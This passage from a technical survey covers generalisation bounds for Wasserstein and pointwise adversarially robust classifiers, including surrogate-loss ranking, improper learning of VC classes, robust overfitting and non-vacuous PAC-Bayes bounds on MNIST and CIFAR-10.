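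Splitting the mass well matters in practice. An earlier distributional attack, which moves all of each image's mass to one destination, reduced the same network's order-2 accuracy to 46.7%. Le and colleagues reduced it to 31.4% by collecting more candidates from that attack and optimising the mass assigned to each.

### When a surrogate loss ranks models wrongly

Training replaces the 0–1 loss with a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which decreases as the true label's score rises relative to the others. Le and colleagues study when ranking models by the Wasserstein robust risk of a surrogate gives the same result as ranking them by robust error rate. Their analysis covers every order $p$, including the pointwise case. The two rankings agree for all samples, radii and models only if the surrogate is a positive multiple of the 0–1 loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, hinge and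 logistic losses don't have this form, because they can be lower for more confident correct answers. A model's very confident correct answers can then offset its errors.

The surrogate, robust cross-entropy, can be lower for a model with a robust error rate of 99% than for one with a rate of zero. For example, with two labels and a pointwise attack, a cautious model that gives the correct label a slightly higher score everywhere never errs, and its cross-entropy is 0.690. A second model is extremely confident and correct at nearly all inputs, but 99% of the data lie within $\varepsilon$ of an input where its two scores are tied. A tie counts as an error and has a cross-entropy of $\log2\approx0.693$, so the second model's robust cross-entropy is about $0.99\times0.693=0.686$. Le and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist at every positive radius and order.

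The theorem allows arbitrary scoring functions, so it does not show how often trained networks behave like this. In an experiment on the CIFAR-10 test set, Le and colleagues compared a reference network with eight others. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher robust cross-entropy than the reference network at all three orders tested. They also found single images for which the network that was wrong had the lower cross-entropy, but they selected those images to show this effect. Both comparisons use the risks that their attack found, which are lower bounds on the true risks.

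Misalignment affects the choice between models more than the validity of a bound. Cross-entropy is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on every error, so the robust error rate is at most the robust cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$. For example, a robust cross-entropy of 0.07 guarantees a robust error rate of at most about 10%. In the example above, both models have values near 0.69, so the bound on the error rate is close to 1, and small differences in cross-entropy do not indicate differences in error rate.

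### Sampling error and attackers need separate radii

A Wasserstein ball can cover sampling error or represent an attacker at test time, and An and Gao treat these uses as separate settings. The radius should stay fixed if the ball represents an attacker, but shrink as data accumulate if it only covers sampling error, because an unnecessarily large ball leads to a worse model.

A radius chosen to cover sampling error therefore does not reliably protect against attacks. For the linear losses on the 784-dimensional cube, a radius of 0.033 covered the typical sampling error at $n=60{,}000$. An attacker who moves every input by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 raises the loss by $0.5\,\|\theta\|_2$, about 15 times the increase allowed by the ball. With six million examples, the sampling radius falls to 0.0033, which makes the shortfall greater. The two effects add up in this linear example, so covering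 both takes a radius of about 0.533.

Enlarging the pointwise radius is a poor way to cover sampling error. If the data form two distant clusters and the sample's proportions differ from those under $P$, the $W_\infty$ distance between the sample and $P$ is as large as the gap between the clusters, as in the two-point example of the first section. The $W_1$ distance is only the gap multiplied by the difference in proportions.

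Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, therefore use both kinds of robustness at once. They put a pointwise attack of radius $\varepsilon$ inside the logistic loss and protect the resulting loss against sampling error with a $W_1$ ball of radius $\eta$. If labels stay fixed and both radii use the same norm, the training objective is

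$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(1+e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*}\Big)+\eta\|\theta\|_*.$$

The weight norm appears twice, once for the attack and once for the Wasserstein ball, but only the attack's effect depends on the margin. With $\|\theta\|_*=4$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the attack raises the loss on an example with margin 2 from 0.127 to 0.184, and the ball adds another 0.04. For an example with margin 11, the attack adds less than 0.00001, but the ball still adds 0.04.

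Selvi and colleagues form the intersection by drawing a second $W_1$ ball around another dataset, such as synthetic data or data from a related source. Its radius is large enough to include the true distribution $P$, and the adversary can use only distributions in both balls. The second ball rules out implausible distributions rather than representing an attacker, which makes training less pessimistic without excluding $P$. The exact problem is NP-hard even with one example in each dataset, so Selvi and colleagues solve a convex relaxation that gives an upper bound on its value.

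They tested the method on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 1,000 training images from MNIST and 1,000 auxiliary images by other writers from a larger collection, EMNIST. The average error rates over 25 repetitions were:

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 128/255 | Largest-coordinate attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.55% | 99.93% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial | 1.55% | 3.36% | 2.60% |
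| Adversarial, with auxiliary data mixed in | 1.19% | 2.54% | 2.38% |
| Adversarial, with one Wasserstein ball | 0.64% | 2.40% | 2.20% |
| Adversarial, with two intersecting balls | 0.53% | 2.12% | 1.95% |

A single ball without auxiliary data did better than mixing in 1,000 extra images. Using the intersection improved the results further, but by a smaller amount. On each of ten other datasets, the intersection also had the lowest error and the single ball had the second lowest.

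Selvi and colleagues prove that their training loss is, with high confidence, an upper bound on the attacked risk, but the proof requires both balls to contain $P$. The radius then falls only as $n^{-1/d}$, and in the experiments they chose the radii by cross-validation instead. For a single ball, the earlier argument for linear classifiers gives a much smaller radius. With inputs of Euclidean length 10 and $n=60{,}000$, the attack increases the required $\eta$ by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, from 0.0816 to 0.0820 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, without any allowance for an unlucky sample. The second ball also becomes a disadvantage as data accumulate, because its radius can never fall below the distance between the two sources, so Selvi and colleagues do not consider the intersection useful with unlimited data.

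### Classes that robust training cannot learn

The Wasserstein theorems described so far analyse *proper* learning, in which training returns a member of the chosen class. Without an attack, proper learning is enough for any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension, because minimising the training error on enough examples finds a nearly optimal member. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that proper learning can fail under pointwise attacks. It constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples, even though some member of the class has no robust error on the data.

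Their construction starts with $3m$ points so far apart that their attack regions do not overlap. The correct label is always positive. Each classifier labels all $3m$ points correctly but misclassifies some input in each of exactly $m$ attack regions. No two classifiers misclassify the same input, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. They then choose one classifier at random and spread the data evenly over the $2m$ points where it is robust.

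A learner given $m$ examples sees at most $m$ of those points. It must return a classifier with $m$ fragile points, and the best it can do is place them among the points it has not seen. At least half of the unseen points carry data, but the learner cannot tell which from the sample. On average, at least $m/2$ of the $2m$ data points are therefore fragile, so the expected robust error rate is at least 25%. Joining such classes for every $m$ gives one class on which such a learner fails at every sample size. The rule "always predict positive" is perfectly robust, but it is not in the class.

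An *improper* learner may return such a rule. Montasser and colleagues show that one exists for every class of finite VC dimension and every pointwise attack. Their learner works as follows:

1. For every small subset of the training data, find a class member that is robustly correct on that subset.
2. Use boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, to form a majority vote that is correct on every allowed change to every training example.
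3. Thin out the vote until a small number $k$ of training examples is enough to reconstruct it.

The last step gives the generalisation bound. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose $k$ examples in order, so at most $n^k$ classifiers can arise in this way. A classifier with robust error rate $e$ survives the other $n-k$ examples with probability at most $(1-e)^{n-k}$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the robust error rate of the vote is therefore at most about

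$$\frac{k\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n-k},$$

which is 0.4% for $k=20$, $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$.

The number $k$ is of the order of the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension, where the dual is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. The dual dimension is comparable to the VC dimension for linear classifiers but can be exponential in it for other classes. When no member of the class is perfectly robust, the excess error falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $1/n$. The method proves what is statistically possible, but it is not a practical algorithm because the number of subsets is far too large.

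The negative result extends to finite orders. If the points are at least $12\varepsilon$ apart and each hidden error lies within $\varepsilon$ of its point, the classifier that generated the data has no error within $11\varepsilon$ of the data. Its order-2 robust error rate is therefore at most $1/121$, or 0.8%. A proper learner's expected rate is at least 25%, because the order-2 risk is never below the pointwise risk. This is consistent with the covering bounds, because their entropy integral is infinite for this class.

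The positive result does not extend as directly. The majority vote must be correct on a set of changes fixed in advance for each example, but under a shared budget the changes available for one example depend on how much of the budget the adversary uses on the others. One can train the vote against pointwise attacks of radius $10\varepsilon$ and add $(1/10)^p$ to the error bound to cover examples moved further than that, which is 0.01 at order 2. The bound then compares the vote with the best classifier at radius $10\varepsilon$, whose error may be far higher than that of the best classifier against the actual adversary.

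### More data for the same accuracy

Robust learning can require more data even when the class of predictors is unrestricted. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two equally likely classes with Gaussian inputs and means $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$, where $\|\theta^\star\|_2=\sqrt d$. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, at most of order $d^{1/4}$. One example is enough for a clean error rate of 1%. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to a constant $\varepsilon\le1/4$, averaging the vectors $y_ix_i$ gives a robust error rate of 1% with on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. Any learning algorithm requires at least about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples to reach that rate.

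The lower bound comes from what the sample leaves uncertain. Draw the true mean from a standard Gaussian distribution and let $\bar z$ be the best estimate of it after $n$ examples. To someone who knows only the sample, a new positive example is Gaussian around $\bar z$ and a new negative one is Gaussian around $-\bar z$, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Both classes now look identical, and every classifier has an expected error rate of one half. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, so the expected robust error rate is at least

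$$\frac12\,\Pr\left\{\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\right\},\qquad v\text{ standard Gaussian in }d\text{ dimensions}.$$

With few examples, the estimate stays close to zero and a small shift is enough to erase it.

The result describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but it is not very informative about particular sample sizes. Suppose every coordinate of the true mean is $\pm1$, and the noise is chosen so that one example gives a clean error rate of 1%. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, averaging needs about 4 examples for a robust error rate of 1% in 784 dimensions and about 14 in 150,528, the dimension of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. In both cases the lower bound is practically zero, even for a single example.

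This attack moves all examples by the same distance, so it satisfies the Wasserstein constraint of every order. The lower bound therefore holds for all orders, but the upper bound does not. In 150,528 dimensions, a classifier that knows the true means still has an order-2 error rate of about 7% at $\varepsilon=0.25$, so no amount of data would bring the error rate of averaging down to 1%.

In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, the amount of data needed depends on both the distribution and the model class. Each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches its class's sign for that coordinate slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But rounding each coordinate to $\pm1$ before classifying undoes every change smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. Under a Wasserstein attack of finite order $p$, at most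 a fraction $\varepsilon^p$ of the mass can move a distance of 1 or more, so with rounding the extra error is at most one percentage point when $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

### Stability of the training algorithm

Stability arguments study the training algorithm rather than the complexity of the model class. Suppose replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss at any point by at most $b$. A training example and a fresh example come from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change any expectation. The expected population risk therefore exceeds the expected training loss by at most $b$. Mustafa and colleagues credit Xing and colleagues (2021) with using stability to study adversarial training.

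For stochastic gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, a short calculation gives $b$. Run the algorithm on two datasets that differ in one example, with the same random choices. A sufficiently small step on a shared example never drives the two sets of parameters apart. A step on the differing example has probability $1/n$ and separates them by at most $2aG$, where $a$ is the step size and $G$ the largest gradient in the parameters. After $T$ steps, the expected difference in loss is at most

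$$\frac{2aG^2T}{n}.$$

With $a=0.001$, $G=1$ and ten passes over 60,000 examples, this is 0.02, regardless of the number of parameters.

A pointwise attack breaks the smoothness this calculation depends on. A tiny change in the parameters can move the worst input from one side of an example to the other, abruptly changing the gradient. Training may then update two nearly identical models differently on the *same* example. This can happen at every step, so the resulting separation between the models does not carry the factor $1/n$.

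A finite-order attack with a large fixed multiplier $\lambda$ avoids the problem. If the loss is smooth in inputs and parameters, and the multiplier exceeds its smoothness constant in the inputs, the worst input is unique and changes gradually with the parameters, so the penalised loss is smooth. The penalised loss is also convex in the parameters if the original loss is, because it is a supremum of convex functions. The calculation above applies when both properties hold, although the permitted step size shrinks as the multiplier approaches the smoothness constant. In the same numerical example, the expected robust risk at budget $\rho$ is at most $\lambda\rho$ plus the expected average penalised loss plus 0.02. Linear classifiers with logistic loss and bounded weights and inputs meet these conditions, but neural networks do not, because their loss is not convex in the parameters.

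### The main bounds side by side

In the table, "no error term" means that the training loss is the upper bound, $k$ is the number of parameters, and the rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Bound | Target | Radius or budget | Complexity measure | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | Clean risk | $\varepsilon$ of order $n^{-1/d}$ | None | No error term | Ball far too large in high dimension |
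| Le and Malick | Clean risk and small shifts | $\rho$ of order $n^{-1/2}$ | Entropy integral | No error term | Needs millions of examples |
| An and Gao, shrinking radius | Clean risk | $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for independent data | Covering number of the parameters | Remainder typically between $n^{-1}$ and $n^{-2/3}$ | Data must satisfy a transport inequality |
| Lee and Raginsky | Risk under finite-order attack | Fixed $\varepsilon$ | Entropy integral | $n^{-1/2}$ | Very large for networks |
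| Birrell and Shen | Excess risk under finite-order attack | Fixed $\varepsilon$ | Entropy integral | $n^{-1/2}$ | Still too large at ordinary sample sizes |
| Sinha and colleagues | Risk under finite-order attack | Fixed $\lambda$, any $\rho$ | Covering numbers | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | Computable only for smooth losses and weak attacks |
| An and Gao, fixed radius | Risk under finite-order or pointwise attack | Small fixed $\varepsilon$ | Rademacher complexity of losses and gradient norms | $n^{-1/2}$ plus a remainder that depends on $\varepsilon$ | Remainder does not vanish as $n$ grows |
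| Selvi and colleagues | Risk under pointwise attack, logistic regression | Fixed attack, ball of order $n^{-1/d}$ | None | No error term | Proven radius far too large in high dimension |
| Khim and Loh | Risk under pointwise attack | Fixed $\varepsilon$ | Rademacher complexity through layer norms | $n^{-1/2}$ | Surrogate can be very loose in deep networks |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Risk under pointwise attack | Fixed set of changes | Covering numbers on a grid of changes | $n^{-1/2}$ | Factor of $\sqrt d$ and large constants |
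| Montasser and colleagues | Error rate under pointwise attack | Any fixed set of changes | VC and dual VC dimension | $n^{-1}$ if a perfect classifier exists, otherwise $n^{-1/2}$ | Impractical learner that must leave the class |

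## How the bounds compare with measured gaps

A bound is tight if its value is close to the risk it bounds. It is predictive if models with larger bounds have larger drops in performance from training to test data. Published experiments on neural networks seldom test either property in full, because most omit the statistical error term or measure something other than the quantity in the theorem. The risks are also measured using attacks that may miss the worst case, so they are lower bounds on the true robust risk.

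### The MNIST certificate without its error term

Sinha and colleagues made an early comparison for Wasserstein attacks. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a fixed multiplier of about 0.37 per unit of squared distance, and it classified at least 99% of the test images correctly. They plotted their certificate, $\lambda\rho$ plus the average penalised training loss, alongside the worst-case loss on the test set. They traced the worst-case loss by attacking the test images with a range of multipliers and recording the average transport cost and loss for each. The certificate stays above the worst-case test loss and comes close to it near the budget reached in training.

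This agreement is limited evidence that the certificate is tight. The worst-case test loss is a concave function of the budget $\rho$. By duality, $\lambda\rho$ plus the average penalised test loss is a straight line that touches this curve from above. The certificate is a parallel line computed from training images instead of test images, so the plot shows only that the average penalised loss is about the same on both sets. The comparison also relies on gradient ascent finding the true maximum, which strong concavity ensured for 98% of the training images.

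Sinha and colleagues left the error term $e_n(t)$ out of the plot. Including it would put the certificate far above the test loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the covering bound adds about 1.1 at $n=60{,}000$ even for the 100-parameter class used earlier, and a convolutional network has many more parameters. The held-out certificate has a much smaller error term and would stay close to the test loss.

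MNIST is also an easy case. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks against pointwise attacks that could change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. On MNIST, the networks reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with a fairly small gap between training and test error. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network classified the whole training set correctly even under attack, but its gap was much larger. It still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise was in accuracy under attack.

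*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) measured a generalisation gap of 27.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for a network trained and tested with seven-step gradient attacks of size 0.157. The gaps were at most about 8 points for ordinary accuracy and for measures that average over random perturbations, so robustness to worst-case perturbations generalised much less well than robustness to random ones.

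### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, the error on attacked training images usually keeps falling, but the error on attacked test images falls at first and then rises partway through. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues drew attention to it in 2020 and found that it typically begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Explicit regularisation and data augmentation did no better than stopping training early.

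Training against a Wasserstein adversary does not prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as training continues. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. They tested it with ten-step pointwise attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. Accuracy under attack fell from a peak of 52.9% to 45.2% by the end of ordinary adversarial training, and from 53.2% to 46.6% with an existing Wasserstein method.

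A complexity term that depends only on the model class cannot explain this decline, because it has the same value at the peak and at the end of training. A bound based on the norms of the trained weights could explain it if the norms grew during the decline. Testing this would require computing the bound at several points during training.

For regression, *Does Order Matter* (2026) proves that fitting noise forces a robust gap. Suppose the outputs contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$ that no model can predict, so the population squared error is at least $\sigma^2$. If the model has slope at most $L$ and mean squared training error $M_n$, a pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the training error to at most $(\sqrt{M_n}+L\varepsilon)^2$. Therefore

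$$\text{robust gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{M_n}+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $M_n=0.01$ and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.21. The same inequality holds for Wasserstein attacks of order 2, since the closed form for linear regression is an upper bound for any model of slope $L$. The expected gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses. If training reliably fits the noise this closely, that complexity must be at least about 0.1, and no valid bound of this type can be smaller. Early in training, when $M_n$ is still close to $\sigma^2$, the inequality does not imply a gap.

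### An adversary that also represents sampling error

Liu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to sampling error, which a ball sized for the attacker leaves out. They therefore give the adversary a second budget $\beta$. The adversary first moves the sample to some distribution $Q'$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, and then replaces $Q'$ with any $Q$ that satisfies

$$H(Q'\|Q)\le\beta,$$

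where $H$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because $Q$ is the second argument, it may put mass where $Q'$ has none. Mixing $Q'$ with a fraction $1-e^{-\beta}$ of new mass, placed anywhere, uses exactly the budget $\beta$. At their default of $\beta=0.1$, the adversary may place 9.5% of the mass on the worst input in the whole space.

Let $D$ be the diameter of the sample space, and let $m$ be the number of balls of radius $r=(\varepsilon/(D+1))^p$ needed to cover it. Liu and colleagues prove that the robust training loss bounds the clean population risk of every model at once, with probability at least

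$$1-e^{-\beta n}\Big(\frac4r\Big)^m.$$

Bounding the risk under a pointwise attack of radius $\varepsilon$ requires a training radius of $\varepsilon+\sigma$ for some $\sigma>0$, and $\sigma$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formula for $r$. The guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters or the slope of the loss. Its proof is another coverage argument, showing that the adversary's set probably contains the true distribution.

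The probability is positive only if $\beta>m\log(4/r)/n$. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments use $p=1$, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $n=50{,}000$. Even with the favourable choice $D=1$, the balls have radius $r=4/255$, so $\log(4/r)$ is 5.54. Two images that differ by more than 8/255 in some colour value cannot share a ball. If every two training images differ by this much, the number of balls $m$ is at least 50,000 and $\beta$ must exceed 5.54. The adversary could then put 99.6% of the mass on the worst input, which makes the guarantee almost trivial. Liu and colleagues argue that $m$ is manageable because CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26, but covering a 26-dimensional cube takes about $10^{39}$ balls of this size.

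The training algorithm also minimises a smaller loss than the one in the theorem. It finds altered images with the existing Wasserstein method and then chooses the weights on those images that give the highest average loss within the divergence budget. It never adds mass elsewhere. The experiments therefore test reweighting as a training method rather than the guarantee. The table gives the peak and final accuracy under ten-step attacks of 8/255, in per cent:

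| Training method | CIFAR-10, 18 layers | CIFAR-100, 18 layers | CIFAR-10, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 52.91, then 45.16 | 29.37, then 21.87 | 55.64, then 48.81 |
| Pointwise with reweighting | 51.23, then 47.32 | 28.35, then 21.15 | 52.45, then 48.45 |
| Wasserstein | 53.23, then 46.60 | 29.35, then 22.07 | 55.82, then 49.01 |
| Wasserstein with reweighting | 51.95, then 48.58 | 28.95, then 23.09 | 53.87, then 51.26 |

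Wasserstein training with reweighting has the highest final accuracy and the smallest decline in all three settings. Against the stronger AutoAttack, its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network is 44.1%, compared with 42.8% for Wasserstein training alone and 41.6% for pointwise training. With weaker test attacks of 4/255, the lead over pointwise training shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.6.

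However, the decline is smaller partly because the peak is lower. If training were stopped at the best moment, the model would do better without reweighting in all three settings. Reweighting also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, to 80.4% at $\beta=0.2$. The decline between two stages of training differs from the gap between training and test risk, so these numbers do not measure how tight any bound is.

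### Attacks and accuracy estimates on published networks

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* tests its attacks on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist pointwise attacks. When perturbations were measured by their largest coordinate, with a radius of 8/255, the networks' average accuracy was 57.7% under AutoAttack and 45.5% under the paper's order-2 Wasserstein attack. When they were measured by Euclidean length, with a radius of 0.5, the averages were 75.8% and 61.7%.

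These results depend heavily on the loss that the attack maximises. At 8/255, accuracy under the order-2 attack was 61.3% with cross-entropy and 79.0% with another common attack loss. Both are higher than the 57.7% under AutoAttack, even though the order-2 ball contains every pointwise attack of the same radius. Only the modified loss, which ignores misclassified images, brought accuracy below AutoAttack's. A certificate may therefore be tighter than a comparison with a distributional attack suggests.

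The same study turns the first-order formula into an estimate of accuracy under attack. Let $A$ and $A_\varepsilon$ be the accuracy without and with the attack, $V(0)$ and $V(\varepsilon)$ the corresponding average losses, and $w$ the average loss on misclassified images. Suppose the attack changes the average losses on correct and misclassified images very little, so that the total loss rises mainly because more images fall into the second group. Solving for the accuracy gives

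$$\frac{A_\varepsilon}{A}\approx\frac{w-V(\varepsilon)}{w-V(0)}.$$

With $w=2.5$, $V(0)=0.5$ and an estimated $V(\varepsilon)$ of 1.1, the network keeps 70% of its accuracy. Under the theorem, the right-hand side is a lower bound only up to a remainder that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$, but it is quick to compute. For a batch of 100 images and a 28-layer wide residual network, computing this estimate and a matching upper bound took 0.55 seconds in total, whereas AutoAttack took 401 seconds.

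The estimate was reliable at small radii across 60 networks tested with $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 20 tested with $\ell_2$ attacks. Under pointwise attacks at radius 8/255, however, it exceeded some networks' measured accuracy under an actual attack. A true lower bound cannot do this, so the formula is not a certificate at that radius. The study also derives guarantees for new data, but these depend on how well the sample covers the true distribution, which introduces a factor of $n^{-1/d}$. With $n = 50{,}000$ images of $d = 3{,}072$ values each, this factor is 0.996. The study leaves empirical tests of these guarantees to future work.

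### Travel times in Madrid and small MNIST networks

Chu compares certificates on a problem with only two inputs. For each of 1,000 random points in Madrid's road network, a small neural network predicts the shortest travel time to the city centre from the point's coordinates. It has two layers of 16 tanh units, and the loss is the absolute error. At a radius of 0.001, Chu tracks the slope certificate, the first-order gradient term, and the adversarial score throughout training. The adversarial score accounts for saturation in the tanh units.

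The score, the slope certificate and the gradient term all rise as the training loss falls, so a closer fit comes with greater sensitivity to the inputs. The score is much lower than the slope certificate and fluctuates less than the gradient term. The comparison shows which upper bound is smaller, but not how close either is to the true robust risk. Measuring that would require a strong attack or an exact calculation. The adversary may also alter the travel times, and each unit of change counts 0.0001 towards the Wasserstein distance. At a radius of 0.001, changes to these outputs alone can raise the average loss by up to 10 units.

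In a second experiment, Chu trains convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with attacks limited in three norms, and repeats each setting ten times. The standard network has four layers, a width of 1,024 and 784 inputs. Other versions change the depth (to two or six layers), the width, or the number of inputs (to 196 or 3,136). The plotted gap between training and test accuracy does not grow sharply with depth or width. It is larger with 196 inputs than with 3,136.

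These results show that bounds with explicit factors of width and depth can overstate how fast the gap grows in practice. They do not test Chu's theorem, which bounds the difference between the adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity of a whole function class. The experiment measures accuracy gaps for individual trained networks, and it uses single-step attacks, which can miss more damaging perturbations. Testing the norm-based bounds would also require the layer norms.

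The effect of input size also does not support Chu's explanation that dimension affects the gap through the factor $n^{-1/d}$. With 1,000 images this factor is 0.965 for 196 inputs and 0.998 for 3,136, so the gap should be slightly *larger* for the larger images. The cause may instead be the relative strength of the attack. If Chu rescaled images to get the different sizes, a 14-by-14 image has about a quarter of the Euclidean length of a 56-by-56 image, so an attack of fixed Euclidean size is about four times as strong relative to it.

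### Complexity measures as predictors

A bound with unrealistic constants could still be useful if it ranked models correctly. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues tested on a large scale whether measures based on margin, smoothness and flatness track the robust generalisation gap. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites this study and earlier work as finding that margin and smoothness measures often correlate strongly with the gap, but in the wrong direction. Beyond some threshold, larger margins may go with worse robust generalisation.

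A gap that grows with the margin does not contradict the pointwise network bounds, whose complexity terms shrink as the margin grows, because each bound is only an upper limit on the gap. Robust overfitting could produce this pattern, since a network that trains for longer can gain margin on attacked training images while it loses accuracy on attacked test images. The pattern still matters for choosing between models, because someone who picked the one with the largest training margin could end up with a larger gap.

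### Which bounds fall below the trivial value

An upper bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more. Bounds for neural networks had this problem even before they accounted for adversarial attacks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) found that leading Rademacher bounds were vacuous for ReLU networks trained in the usual way on real data. Bounds based on VC dimension are vacuous on MNIST with only 72 units in a fully connected first layer, because that layer has about 56,000 weights, nearly as many as there are training images.

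That paper obtained values below 1 with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal Q$ chosen during training. The bound's complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\mathcal Q$ from a distribution $\mathcal Q_0$ fixed without the training data. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ for each weight, this divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s^2$, so the number of weights affects it only through that distance.

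Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, extend the method to pointwise Euclidean attacks. They report the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind, for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a network from $\mathcal Q$.
2. Add Gaussian noise to each training image many times, and let the network's predictions on the noisy copies vote.
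3. Count the image as correct only if the true label wins by enough to rule out an error anywhere within the attack radius. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 per pixel and an attack radius of 0.5, it must win at least 84% of the vote.
4. Insert the resulting error rate into the PAC-Bayes bound, with allowances for the finite number of networks and noisy copies.

Suppose the certified error rate on 60,000 training images is 5%, the centres of the two distributions are 10 apart, and $s=0.1$. The divergence is then 5,000, and with 95% confidence the error rate under attack on new data is at most about 19%, before the allowances in step 4. The bound applies to randomly drawn networks that vote over noisy copies, not to a single network in ordinary use. A bound below 1 can also still be weak, since guessing among ten equally common classes has an error rate of 90%.

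Mustafa and colleagues (2024) say that the network bounds of Yin and colleagues, Khim and Loh, and Awasthi and colleagues do not meet even this standard on modern networks. They say the same of the covering bound that Mustafa, Lei and Kloft published in 2022, a 2023 PAC-Bayes bound by Xiao and colleagues that contains a product of spectral norms, and the bounds in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018). The 2018 paper derives PAC-Bayes bounds for three known attack methods, including the Wasserstein training of Sinha and colleagues, but each bound covers only the method it was derived for.

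Some newer PAC-Bayes work uses the bound as a guide for training rather than as a certificate. *S2O* (2026) uses a robust PAC-Bayes bound that depends on the determinant and spectral norm of the weight correlation matrix, and takes these statistics into account during adversarial training. Training this way can improve a network even if the bound is vacuous.

For finite-order Wasserstein attacks, the class-wide covering bounds are vacuous on networks of ordinary size, and the exact bound of Le and Malick needs far more examples than MNIST or CIFAR-10 contains. A held-out certificate can fall below 1 if the penalised loss is computable and the network is robust enough.

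A PAC-Bayes bound for pointwise attacks also bounds the error rate under finite-order attacks, without test data. By Markov's inequality, the error rate under an order-2 attack of radius 0.1 exceeds the pointwise error rate at radius 0.5 by at most $(0.1/0.5)^2=0.04$. In the example above, the pointwise bound of 19% gives an order-2 bound of about 23%.
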